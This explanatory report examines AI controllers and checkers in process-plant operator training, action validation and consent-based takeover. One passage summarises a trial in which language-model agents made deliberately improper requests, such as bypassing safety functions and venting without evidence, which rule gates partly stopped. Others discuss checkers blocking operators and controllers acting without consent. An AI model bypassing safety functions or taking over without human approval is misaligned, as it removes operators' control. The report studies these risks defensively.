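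When the comparison comes after the exercise, the trainee handles the whole upset without the controller's advice and then sees what the controller would have done. The replay should start the controller from the state the trainee had reached at each important decision, because the best move for a plant in good condition may not help in the conditions the trainee faced. It should compare results as well as moves, since two different moves can both work.

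Researchers have tested this kind of feedback in surgical training. *Selected abstracts from the 2021 simulation summit* (2021) describes a randomised trial in which medical students practised removing a simulated tumour five times, with feedback after each attempt, and then attempted a more complex and realistic case. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* reports that, in this trial, automated feedback improved performance in both the practice attempts and the realistic case. Of the 23 students who received it, 22 said they would rather learn from the AI and a human expert together.

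A later meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, pooled four studies with 268 participants. Experts rated participants' skills slightly higher after AI tutoring than after expert instruction, but the certainty of this finding was low, and the AI groups reported more mental load from how the material was delivered. These results give a plant little reason to replace its instructor with an AI tutor.

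### Choosing which faults to practise

The controller can also help generate hard scenarios. If trainees practise only faults that they can already handle, they learn little, and the same is true of faults that are hopelessly beyond them. Srivastava and colleagues measure how much there is to learn from a state $s$ roughly as

$$L(s) = E[R_{\text{with help}} \mid s] - E[R_{\text{alone}} \mid s],$$

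the difference between the expected score with and without help. Suppose a trainee scores 90 alone and 92 with help on a stuck valve, 10 and 15 on a total power failure, and 40 and 80 on a biased pressure gauge. The differences are 2, 5 and 40, so the gauge comes next.

Srivastava and colleagues tested driving assistance that steered learners toward such states, with 30 people in a racing simulator and 30 in a parking simulator. Racers who practised with it improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary assistance. Racers who practised with no help improved even more, though they collided more than twice as often during practice and their driving was less smooth. Crashes in a plant simulator do no harm, so practice without help is a strong alternative to every method here. In the parking test, the new assistance did clearly better mainly when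 people had to start from an angle they hadn't practised, and operators need that sort of skill to handle an unfamiliar fault.

Two other systems choose exercises by skill. *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans* (2022) used RL methods to break parking and handwriting into skills and build drills from them. Learners improved by around 40% more than those who practised the whole task, and drills tailored to the individual gave up to 25% further improvement. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) picked which racing skills each student should practise, and its students improved more than those who practised by themselves. A start-up sequence similarly divides into skills such as filling a vessel or bringing a column up to temperature, but the operator also has to practise joining them together.

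The learnability formula gives a value near zero for faults that neither the operator nor the controller can handle, because the score is low both with and without help. The program will then drop those faults from the lessons. The losses of condenser cooling in *OperAItor*, where no single action on the list kept the plant within limits, would be an example. Operators need to practise these faults most of all, because the right response may be an early and orderly shutdown. Instructors should therefore set a list of faults that everyone has to practise, and let the program choose only the rest.

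### Practice at spotting wrong advice

If the plant will also use the controller as an adviser, trainees need to see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that detected and diagnosed faults. They told all the students that the aid could be wrong. For half of the students, it also missed two of the ten faults during practice.

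Practising with an aid that sometimes missed faults helped students a great deal, but only with that kind of failure. In the test, 18% of the students who had this practice overlooked the first fault that the aid failed to report, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By the second miss, the groups were about equally good at noticing, which suggests that the students who had only been warned had learned from the first one.

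An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse. Students who practised with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but watched the system no more closely when the aid reported nothing. The later experiment had only 24 students, so its percentages are rough. Instructors should still include missed faults, wrong diagnoses and wrong settings, because the pattern suggests that practice with one may not carry over to another.

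Operators can also open the right displays and still follow wrong advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which used the same kind of simulation, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed a wrong diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 had opened every display they needed to see that it was wrong, but they had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake. Before trainees look at a gauge, an exercise should therefore make them say what reading they expect if the advice is right.

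### Skill without help, and a fair test of it

A trainee's score with the controller running says little about what the trainee can do alone. Fan separates the output of assisted work from unaided ability, and defines learning as

$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0,$$

where $K_0$ and $K_1$ are unaided ability before and after a period of use. Take two invented groups that both start at 50. One practises with the controller, scores 90 with it and 65 without it. The other practises alone, and reaches 70. The first group looks far better during training but has learned less, 15 points against 20.

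Using an AI assistant can quickly make people worse at working without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant for 11 fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On three further problems, this group solved 71%, compared with 77% for people who had never had the assistant. Within the group, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this last comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers lowered their scores, though all the groups had done about equally well on a pretest.

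A fair test for operators would go as follows:

1. Everyone handles a few upsets unaided, and the researchers then divide them into two groups at random.
2. Both groups get the same scenarios, hours and instructors, but only one has the controller.
3. Everyone handles a new set of upsets unaided. Some involve faults from training and others don't. At least one runs on an altered simulator, with a slower valve for instance, to expose habits that depend on its quirks.
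4. Everyone repeats the test some weeks later, with fresh scenarios and no simulator practice in between.

Graders shouldn't know which operators trained with the controller. They should record whether the plant stayed within its limits, how long it spent outside them, and whether the operator identified the fault. They shouldn't score how closely operators matched the controller's actions, because that would reward imitation.

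Such a trial needs more people than most plants have. Each group needs about 64 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If scores on the first test correlate at 0.7 with scores on the later one, adjusting for the first test cuts this to about 33. Several plants with similar equipment would probably have to run the trial together.

The delay before retesting matters because early gains can fade. *Procedural skill retention and decay*, a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months without practice, and half of the speed they gained after about 13 months. Accuracy falls by around 0.08 standard deviations a month, so a retest after six weeks would show only a small part of the decline. A further test at six months would be more useful for deciding how often operators need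 a refresher. *What should I do now?* reports a trial of virtual-reality emergency refreshers with 24 trainee chemical technicians, and notes that the chemical industry has no refresher standard comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

Manzey and colleagues' experiment has some of these features and comes from process control. Its 56 students managed faults by hand for 40 minutes. Three groups then worked with different aids for three more sessions while a fourth continued by hand, and in the last session everyone worked by hand again. Students whose aid had given a diagnosis, with or without a list of actions, had become much better at keeping the oxygen level in range, while those whose aid had also carried out the actions had become slightly worse. The difference was significant only after the researchers combined the two groups that had improved, and the last session was on the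 same day and used familiar kinds of fault. The result is still a reason to have trainees carry out the actions themselves.

### Skill loss among professionals

Well-trained operators can still lose skill if a controller later helps them every day. Estimates of this loss vary across studies of other professions.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly gave or denied AI help to software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Developers with AI averaged 50% on a later quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary of the trial by the AI company Anthropic. The gap was largest on debugging questions, the part of programming most like fault diagnosis. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. The trial measured failure to acquire a skill, which matters more for a new operator than for one with twenty years at the same plant.

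The most direct evidence on how using AI affects people's existing skills comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before routine use of AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before, during and after AI use. Less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rate after AI use was no real improvement on the rate before it. For experienced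 doctors, the rates were 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. The fall that Budzyń and colleagues found multiplies the odds of a detection by about 0.73, while the Norwegian estimate for all the doctors was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.11. But the studies counted different kinds of growth, and the doctors may have used the AI differently. In both studies, the doctors kept steering the instrument and searching throughout. An operator whose controller diagnoses the fault and picks the setting gives up more of the task, so the Norwegian result offers limited reassurance that plant operators would keep their skills.

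Plants should therefore test their own operators in regular simulator sessions with the adviser switched off. These sessions would also give the operators practice, and falling scores would show that the sessions should be held more often.

### AI in nuclear plant simulators

Nuclear stations already train crews in simulators, so simulators are a natural place to add AI. In 2026 GSE Solutions, which builds plant simulators, and Nuclearn, which makes AI software for the nuclear industry, worked on adding AI to nuclear simulators. Adding AI isn't evidence that crews learn more, so a station considering the product should ask how crews who trained with it and crews who didn't performed on tests taken without AI help.

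*iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a research system that connects a three-dimensional virtual plant to a reactor simulator, so that equipment in the virtual rooms responds as it would in a real plant. A chatbot tracks the trainee's movements and the state of the equipment and gives guidance during the exercise. Afterwards, a second program writes a performance report from the records of the virtual plant and the chatbot.

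The paper describes this training as effective and efficient. However, a report on an exercise guided by the chatbot reflects both the trainee's performance and the chatbot's help. The designers could fix this by having the trainee repeat each type of exercise with the chatbot off and reporting that score separately. Unlike a learned controller, the chatbot guides a person through tasks and doesn't compute settings for the plant. A station could use both, with the controller supplying the move and the chatbot asking the trainee to explain it. An instructor would first have to check the explanation that the chatbot will accept.

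## Checking the operator's actions before they take effect

In action validation, the operator enters a command and software warns if it looks wrong, which reverses their roles in decision support. For example, if an operator types a nitrogen flow of 42 cubic metres an hour instead of 4.2, the software can catch the error before the valve moves.

Abbas and colleagues propose using a learned controller to check the operator's actions before they take effect, but their experiment on the formaldehyde plant tested only advice, so it provides no evidence on whether such checks would help.

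In 2007, Lee and Seong described operation-validation systems for nuclear control rooms. Later systems used neural networks to check whether operators were following procedures and to forecast how the plant's readings would change after an operator's action.

### Three tests of one valve setting

A checker can test whether an action follows the written procedure, whether it differs from what the learned controller would do, or whether a forecast shows that it would bring the plant to a limit. These tests can give conflicting results for the same action.

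The methanol tank from the formaldehyde experiment can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The automatic pressure control has failed, so the operator switches the nitrogen valve to manual and enters a flow of 4.2 cubic metres an hour. The setting passes a check against the procedure, which allows 4 to 7. The learned controller would choose 5.6. The operator's setting is 25% lower, so a checker that tolerates a 10% difference gives a warning. A third check forecasts the tank pressure, which is now 1.20 bar and is predicted to fall by 0.05 bar an hour. It would reach the low limit of 1.10 bar in two hours, so the setting fails if the forecast covers three hours but passes if it covers only 30 minutes.

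Suppose the pump is drawing methanol out unusually fast, and the operator enters 7.5. The controller would choose 7.4, and the forecast pressure is steady. The entry fails only the procedure test, probably because whoever wrote the procedure assumed a normal pump speed.

A single risk score would hide these differences. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating actions that language models recommend in plants, tests evidence, authority, procedure and physical consequences separately. An action that fails any one of these tests is ineligible. That rule makes sense for a machine's proposals, but it would reject the operator's sensible choice of 7.5. An operator's screen should also keep the results separate, and show which test failed and why.

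Misra and colleagues also count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor. A checker could likewise prompt the operator to confirm the flow on a second gauge instead of flagging the setting as wrong.

### What a procedure test can catch

Procedure tests are good at catching slips such as a skipped step or the wrong pump. Such a test might include rules like those Vyas and Mercangöz applied to language-model agents. Before changing a set point, the agent had to cite relevant readings and confirm that the control loop was in automatic and its measurement verified. Before opening the valve that vents the reactor, it also had to provide a recovery plan and evidence about pressure. In an offline trial, a program made deliberately improper requests in 20 cases, and the rules stopped it in 12: four attempts to bypass a safety function, six requests for venting or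 emergency cooling without the required evidence, and two requests that skipped steps.

These rules often rejected proposals because of incomplete records, such as a missing step or a citation to evidence that wasn't in the log. An operator handling an upset has no time to fill in such records, so a checker for people would itself have to collect the readings from the DCS.

A checker also needs to know which clicks make up each step. *AutoGraph* (2025) links the instructions in nuclear procedures to the buttons and displays on the operator's screens, and flags steps that need several actions in a row, where operators are more likely to make mistakes. It identified these steps with 100% accuracy, but the task is easy because the software only has to find more than one action on the path. It flags the steps in advance and doesn't check what the operator then does.

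A check that the operator is following a procedure correctly cannot detect that the operator has chosen the wrong procedure. For example, an operator who mistakes a failed flow meter for a failed valve can follow the valve procedure without error and pass the check.

### What a forecast test can catch

A forecast can reveal a problem with an action that breaks no rule. For example, the set point that made the leaking drum empty faster was within the allowed range.

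Vyas and Mercangöz measure how close a forecast comes to a limit with a margin. For a lower limit $L$, it is

$$m = \frac{s - L}{s_{\text{nom}} - L},$$

where $s$ is the predicted reading and $s_{\text{nom}}$ its normal value. The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. In the methanol tank, a nitrogen flow of 4.2 leaves the pressure at 1.175 bar after 30 minutes, for a margin of 0.75. If the pressure would have fallen to 1.12 bar with no action, the margin without the action is 0.2. Their rule rejects an action that lowers the smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing, so this one passes easily.

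The rule also rejects any action whose forecast crosses a protective limit, which is too strict during an upset. Suppose the plant will shut down in 10 minutes if nobody acts, and cutting the feed would delay the shutdown to 25 minutes. The 30-minute forecast still crosses the limit, so the rule rejects the cut, even though 15 extra minutes might be enough to start a spare pump.

Another of their checkers more sensibly ranks a later shutdown above an earlier one, but it first looks for an action that fully restores the plant within the 30 minutes. When GPT-5 nano was deciding repeatedly, its first proposal met that standard in only 3% of decisions. A checker that applied this standard to operators might warn them about nearly everything they did. Checkers should instead warn only when the forecast for an action is worse than the forecast for doing nothing, and otherwise show only the predicted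 time to the limit.

The forecast also has to cover connected equipment. In one simulated fault, the reactor's hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity, and language-model agents responded by repeatedly cutting throughput and changing the pressure set point. In two runs, a drum on the distillation column ran low and stopped the plant at about 237 and 246 minutes, after the vent fault had ended. A forecast of reactor pressure alone would not have predicted these shutdowns.

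Many plants have no detailed simulator, but a neural network can learn to forecast from a plant's records. In *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) trained one on two years of records from the full-scale Avedøre wastewater plant, covering 906,815 time steps with 43% of the values missing. Given a planned series of control settings, the network predicts five quantities, including ammonium and dissolved oxygen. It is meant for comparing plans 12 to 36 hours ahead. Its error was 40 to 46% lower than a rival type of network's, and its forecasts of ammonium, nitrate and oxygen stayed more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

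Simethy and colleagues intend the network for offline use, and using it as a live checker would be more demanding. They could measure its accuracy only on settings that the plant had used. When they changed the oxygen set point, predicted ammonium shifted by between −2.3 and +1.4, but nobody knows how the real plant would have responded. Operators' mistakes tend to be unusual actions, so the records contain the least evidence about the actions whose effects a checker most needs to predict.

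### Why a different setting is weak evidence of a mistake

A learned controller picks the setting with the highest estimated score, but many other settings may be nearly as good. Near the best setting $a^*$, the loss from choosing $a$ instead is often roughly

$$\text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}k\,(a - a^*)^2,$$

where $k$ measures how sharply the score falls away. If the controller would choose 5.6 and the operator chooses 4.2, the loss is about 0.01 when $k$ is 0.01, and about 1 when $k$ is 1. The same difference of 1.4 can be trivial or serious, and a checker that measures only the difference can't tell which.

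A checker could instead compare the scores that the controller's critic networks estimate for the two settings. That is an improvement, but the critics learn mostly from actions close to the controller's own, so their estimates for an unusual human action may be inaccurate.

Even an action that does lower the score may not be a mistake, because the operator may know something the reward leaves out, such as that the valve sticks above 5 or that a technician will have the automatic control working again in ten minutes. In the formaldehyde experiment, the procedure and the controller could give different flows, so a checker that flagged differences from the controller could have warned people for following the procedure exactly.

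Some differences deserve more attention, such as when the operator closes a valve that the controller would open. The checker could then run a forecast and warn the operator only if the forecast is also bad.

### Why most warnings can be false

Mistakes are rare compared with correct actions, so even a good checker can produce mostly false warnings. If a fraction $p$ of actions are wrong, and the checker catches a fraction $c$ of them and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the good ones, the share of warnings that are right is

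$$\frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose operators take 2,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong. A checker that catches 90% of the wrong actions and flags 2% of the good ones gives 9 true warnings and about 40 false ones, so only about 18% of its warnings are right. Catching all ten mistakes would raise this to about 20%. For half of its warnings to be right, the checker could flag only 9 good actions, or about 0.45% of them.

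That target is demanding. Even the best anomaly detector in Mittag and colleagues' comparison had a far higher false-alarm rate, though it was used to detect abnormal conditions rather than human mistakes.

Requiring two tests to agree before giving a warning can greatly reduce false warnings. Suppose 10 of 2,000 actions are mistakes, and each test catches 90% of mistakes and flags 2% of good actions. If the tests' errors are independent, together they give about 8 true warnings and 1 false one. In practice the tests share sensors and often a model of the plant, so their errors overlap. If the second test also flags 30% of the good actions that the first one flagged, there are about 12 false warnings, and 40% of all warnings are right.

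A checker's catch rate is hard to measure in service because operators make few mistakes. If a checker catches 9 mistakes out of only 10, its true catch rate could plausibly lie between about 56% and nearly 100%. Engineers therefore need a simulator in which they can plant many more mistakes.

### How people respond to warnings

Designers tend to set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation so that the alarms miss very little. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the resulting cry-wolf phenomenon, in which people trust the system less after many false alarms and respond more slowly and less often. They may also switch it off. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* recounts how the crew of a Scottish fishing boat deactivated a flooding alarm that kept waking them for no reason. Three of them drowned when the boat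 flooded in April 2016.

Prescribing software is the closest large-scale parallel to action validation, because it checks the orders that doctors enter. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, doctors override more than 90% of drug-allergy alerts in current systems. At two large medical centres, the rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Many, but not all, of these overrides are reasonable. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts inappropriate because they exposed patients to risks such as seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

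The evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with collision warnings at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms. In one study false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. So it would be wrong to treat 18% or 50% as a threshold at which operators start or stop paying attention.

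Still, a less sensitive checker can prevent more mistakes if operators act on a larger share of its warnings. In the invented example, suppose operators act on half of the first checker's warnings, and so correct 4.5 mistakes out of 10. A second checker catches only 80% of mistakes, but it flags only 0.45% of good actions, and operators act on 90% of its warnings, so they correct 7.2 mistakes out of 10.

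People don't always act on accurate warnings, however. AI Consult, a tool at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, uses a language model to check clinicians' decisions during a visit. In a randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

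The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

Results based on written records had looked better. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the same tool over 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had access to the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

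*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between records and results in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan, then revised it after getting comments from a language model. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the examining doctor's.

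Clinics differ from control rooms, where the effect of an action may show up on a screen within minutes. But these studies are a good reason to judge a checker by what happens to the plant rather than by how often operators' entries match the procedure afterwards.

### Warn, delay, call someone or block

The mildest response to a suspect action is a warning that the operator can dismiss. AI Consult shows clinicians a green tick when it finds no concern, a yellow bell when it has advice they may open, and a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing. The first design had no green tick, and clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. A tick would also show a plant operator that the check had run.

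Korom and colleagues report other practical lessons that carry over to a plant:

- Checks came too late if they ran only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, because the clinician had already explained the plan. A plant's checker should run as soon as the operator enters a value, before anyone sends a technician to a valve.
- Acknowledging one red alert could set off another check, which led to a cycle of pop-ups.
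- Many simultaneous checks slowed the system down. Penda had to rewrite it to return answers in under three seconds on average.

The checker could also hold a suspect command briefly so that the operator can cancel it. This suits an action that is hard to reverse and not urgent, such as adding a catalyst. In a fast upset, though, ten 20-second holds would use 200 of the 480 seconds in the earlier time budget.

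A stronger measure is to require a second person's agreement. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes "hard stops" that release an order only after a call to an expert such as a pharmacist. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* reports that doctors at one hospital had to phone the laboratory to override alerts about certain repeat tests, and did so for only 3% of the alerts. The low rate may mean that the alerts were usually right, or just that doctors found phoning a nuisance. The delay is normally acceptable for a repeat blood test, but may not be when an operator needs to move a valve during a plant upset.

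The strongest response a checker can make is to block the action. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* describes an alert about blood clots at an English hospital. It appeared for every medicine, and the doctor could not prescribe until they had completed an assessment or pressed an override button and given a reason. Staff described delays to urgent medicines. Some medicines were never prescribed because the doctor had forgotten to press the button. One doctor discovered such an omission only when a colleague asked why a patient's potassium was missing.

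Blocking is most dangerous in an emergency that is new to the checker. Suppose a pipe from a vessel has ruptured and is spraying hot liquid into a pump room. The operator wants to drain the vessel into a tank that is normally off limits. The procedure doesn't cover this, so the action fails the procedure test. The controller was never trained on a rupture and would hold the vessel at its normal level. The forecast doesn't include the rupture, so it shows only the vessel running dry and shutting down the plant. All three tests count against the operator's action even though it is right, and their agreement makes the block look justified.

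Under eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, a US nuclear plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate action within the conditions is immediately apparent. A senior operator, or someone with an equivalent licence, must approve the action first. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that, under a similar rule, a licensed senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may give this approval. A learned checker shouldn't take away a choice that the regulator has deliberately left to the people on shift. Only interlocks should block actions, since engineers design each one for a known hazard and can test it.

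### Overriding the checker

An override should take one deliberate movement, such as holding down a button for two seconds, and should send the command at once. It has to work even if the checker's computer has failed. The screen should confirm that the equipment has received the command, so that operators don't repeat the English doctors' mistake of believing a held order had gone through. If the plant requires a second approval, a senior operator in the control room should be able to give it aloud and record it afterwards.

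After the operator overrides a warning, the checker should stop repeating it but keep checking other actions. It should warn about that action again only if the situation changes, for example if the predicted time before the plant reaches a limit drops from an hour to ten minutes.

Operators shouldn't have to type a reason for an override during an upset, and most of what they typed would be useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings of letters.

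The system can automatically record the readings at the time, the command, the test that failed, the forecast, how long the operator took to override, and what the plant did over the next few hours, which is most of what matters. A supervisor can ask the operator why after the upset. The log may also show whether the operator did what they said they would. The most common reason for an override in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* was "will monitor as recommended", and a plant's screen logs could show whether the operator went back to the display.

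If managers rank plant operators by how often they override warnings, an operator worried about their ranking might obey a bad warning. Penda tracked how often clinicians left a red alert unresolved and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, which helped to reduce the rate. But experts in the later trial considered about 4% of the red alerts unsafe or inappropriate.

Engineers should use the log to find faults in the checker. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives examples from a hospital. One alert went off whenever doctors opened a list of medicines before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another was based on old diagnoses instead of the reason for the current admission. If operators override the same warning nearly every time and the plant comes to no harm, the rule behind it is probably wrong, and engineers should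 correct or remove it.

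## Asking the operator for permission to take over

A warning leaves the recovery to the operator, who may be too busy to carry it out. In an automation request, the system estimates that the operator is overloaded or likely to fail, offers to have the learned controller run the recovery, and proceeds only if the operator consents.

Abbas and colleagues propose that a learned controller ask the operator for permission to take over, but their formaldehyde experiment didn't test this role or action validation. The experiment supplied the logs for a model meant to predict when an operator will fail.

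### What prompts a request

O'Hara and colleagues distinguish adaptable automation, in which the operator chooses when to hand over work, from adaptive automation, which reassigns work by itself when a trigger occurs. An automation request combines the two, because a trigger prompts the request but the operator decides whether to grant it.

The controller can ask to take over in response to an event, such as an alarm flood, or a measurement of how the operator is doing. An event is easy to check, but it prompts the same offer whether the operator is coping well or lost. Measurements can in principle distinguish these cases, but Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005) warn in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* that the method then needs tailoring to each person, because people differ in how much they can handle.

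Abbas and colleagues analyse the logs with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of something that changes from one time step to the next and cannot be observed directly. Their model sorts the operator's condition into three hidden states. It uses process values, alarms and the operator's clicks to estimate the present state and predict the next one.

At each step, the model updates its probabilities by

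$$b_{t+1}(j) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid j)\,\sum_i b_t(i)\,A_{ij},$$

where $b_t(i)$ is the probability that the operator is in state $i$ now, $A_{ij}$ is the chance of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ in one step, and $P(o_{t+1} \mid j)$ is how likely the new log entries are if the operator is in state $j$.

Suppose the states correspond to coping, strained and failing, with present probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. (The labels and numbers are invented.) A coping operator has a 20% chance of becoming strained at the next step. A strained one has a 20% chance of recovering and a 20% chance of starting to fail, and a failing one has a 20% chance of improving to strained. Before new data arrive, the predicted probabilities for the next step are 54%, 32% and 14%. Then the operator leaves three alarms unanswered while opening one display after another. If that behaviour has a probability of 0.1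 in a coping operator, 0.3 in a strained one and 0.6 in a failing one, the probabilities become 23%, 41% and 36%, so the estimated chance that the operator is failing has risen from 10% to 36% in one step.

### What 95.8% accuracy leaves open

Abbas and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.8% in the alarm-flood scenario, which is hard to interpret without knowing how well a trivial method would do. If operators change state once every 25 steps on average, a program that always predicts "no change" is right 96% of the time but misses every moment when a request would be useful. A better test would score only the steps at which the operator's state changed.

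The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on how the correct state is defined. Hidden states aren't labelled in the logs. A hidden Markov model usually finds them by grouping similar stretches of data, and people name the groups afterwards. If the "correct" next state is the one that the model itself later infers, high accuracy shows only that the model is consistent. To test whether it can predict that an operator is about to lose control of the plant, researchers have to compare its predictions with an outcome such as a missed alarm response or a shutdown.

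Engineers who want to use the figure at their plant should also confirm that it was measured on people whose logs were not used to fit the model. If the researchers split the data by time step, some minutes from each volunteer are in the fitting set and others are in the test set, and the model can do well by learning that volunteer's habits. A stricter test is to leave out one person, fit the model to everyone else, predict the missing person's states, and repeat this for each person. Even that would cover only volunteers like these, mostly students, on one simulated plant. An experienced operator might click very little because nothing needs doing, and a model fitted to novices could mistake this for paralysis.

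Logistic regression, a simpler method, avoids some of these problems because it predicts an outcome that people can observe, such as whether the operator answers an alarm in time. It adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}.$$

With an invented starting value of −3 and a weight of 0.4 per unanswered alarm, five unanswered alarms give a 27% chance of failure and eight give 55%. An engineer can read the weights and question them. A Bayesian network, which is an influence diagram without the decisions and costs, can make the same kind of prediction even when some inputs are missing. Both models need the same test on people whose data were not used to fit them.

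When failures are rare, many of the warnings from any of these predictors can be false, as with a checker of operators' actions. Suppose 5% of episodes would end in failure, and a predictor is right 95% of the time both for episodes that would fail and for those that wouldn't. In 1,000 episodes, it would catch about 47.5 of the 50 failures and give false warnings in about 47.5 of the other 950 episodes, so only half of its warnings would be right. A program that never gave a warning would also be 95% accurate, since 95% of the episodes end well.

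### A rule for asking

Whether half is good enough depends on what a needless request costs. The system should ask when

$$(p_{\text{operator}} - p_{\text{controller}})\,L > C,$$

where $p_{\text{operator}}$ is the chance of failure if the operator carries on alone, $p_{\text{controller}}$ is the chance if the controller takes over, $L$ is the loss from a failure and $C$ is the cost of interrupting. If the chances are 30% and 5%, the loss is 100 and the interruption costs 2, then the gain is 25, well above 2. After a warning from the predictor above, the operator's chance of failure is 50% and the gain is 45. A predictor that is wrong half the time can therefore still justify a request, provided that interruptions are cheap.

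The rule depends on both the operator's and the controller's chances of failure, but a model of the operator estimates only the first. The two are likely to rise together, because an upset that a trained operator can't handle may also be one that was missing from the controller's training. In an upset like the losses of condenser cooling in *OperAItor*, the operator and the controller might each fail 90% of the time. Asking to take over would then gain nothing and use up time that the operator needs for an orderly shutdown.

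The simple rule also assumes that the operator will accept. Suppose the operator refuses, and the distraction raises the chance of failure from 30% to 35%. If the operator accepts with probability $q$, the average chance of failure after a request is

$$0.05q + 0.35(1-q) = 0.35 - 0.30q.$$

If the loss and the harm from interruption are the same as before, asking does more good than harm only if $q$ is above about 23%. When operators have learned to dismiss requests, asking can be harmful no matter how good the controller is.

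Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, made a related calculation for LookOut, a program at Microsoft that read emails and offered to make calendar entries. Depending on the probability that the user wanted help, LookOut did nothing, asked, or went ahead. If wanted help brings a benefit $B$ and unwanted help does harm $H$, going ahead beats doing nothing when the probability is above

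$$p^* = \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

With a benefit of 60 and a harm of 20, the threshold is 25%. A plant that requires consent has to remove the third option, going ahead without an answer, from the program, so that the controller can't choose it however high the probability is.

### A limited budget of attention

A fixed penalty per interruption is too lenient on a system that interrupts often, since the tenth request in an hour is more of a nuisance than the first. Antoine Marot and colleagues dealt with this in a power-grid contest by giving the human a limited attention budget. Computer agents ran a simulated grid and had to alert a human when trouble was coming. Each alert used up some of the budget, so an agent that called for help at every difficulty would have none left for the serious ones.

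The contest's agents were already in control and asked a person to step in, whereas an automation request asks the operator to let the system take over. The budget works the same way in both cases. Suppose the system has one request left for the shift, and there is a 40% chance of a later upset in which a request would bring a net gain of 23. Saving the request is then worth about 9, so the system should use it now for a net gain of 23 but not for a net gain of 3.

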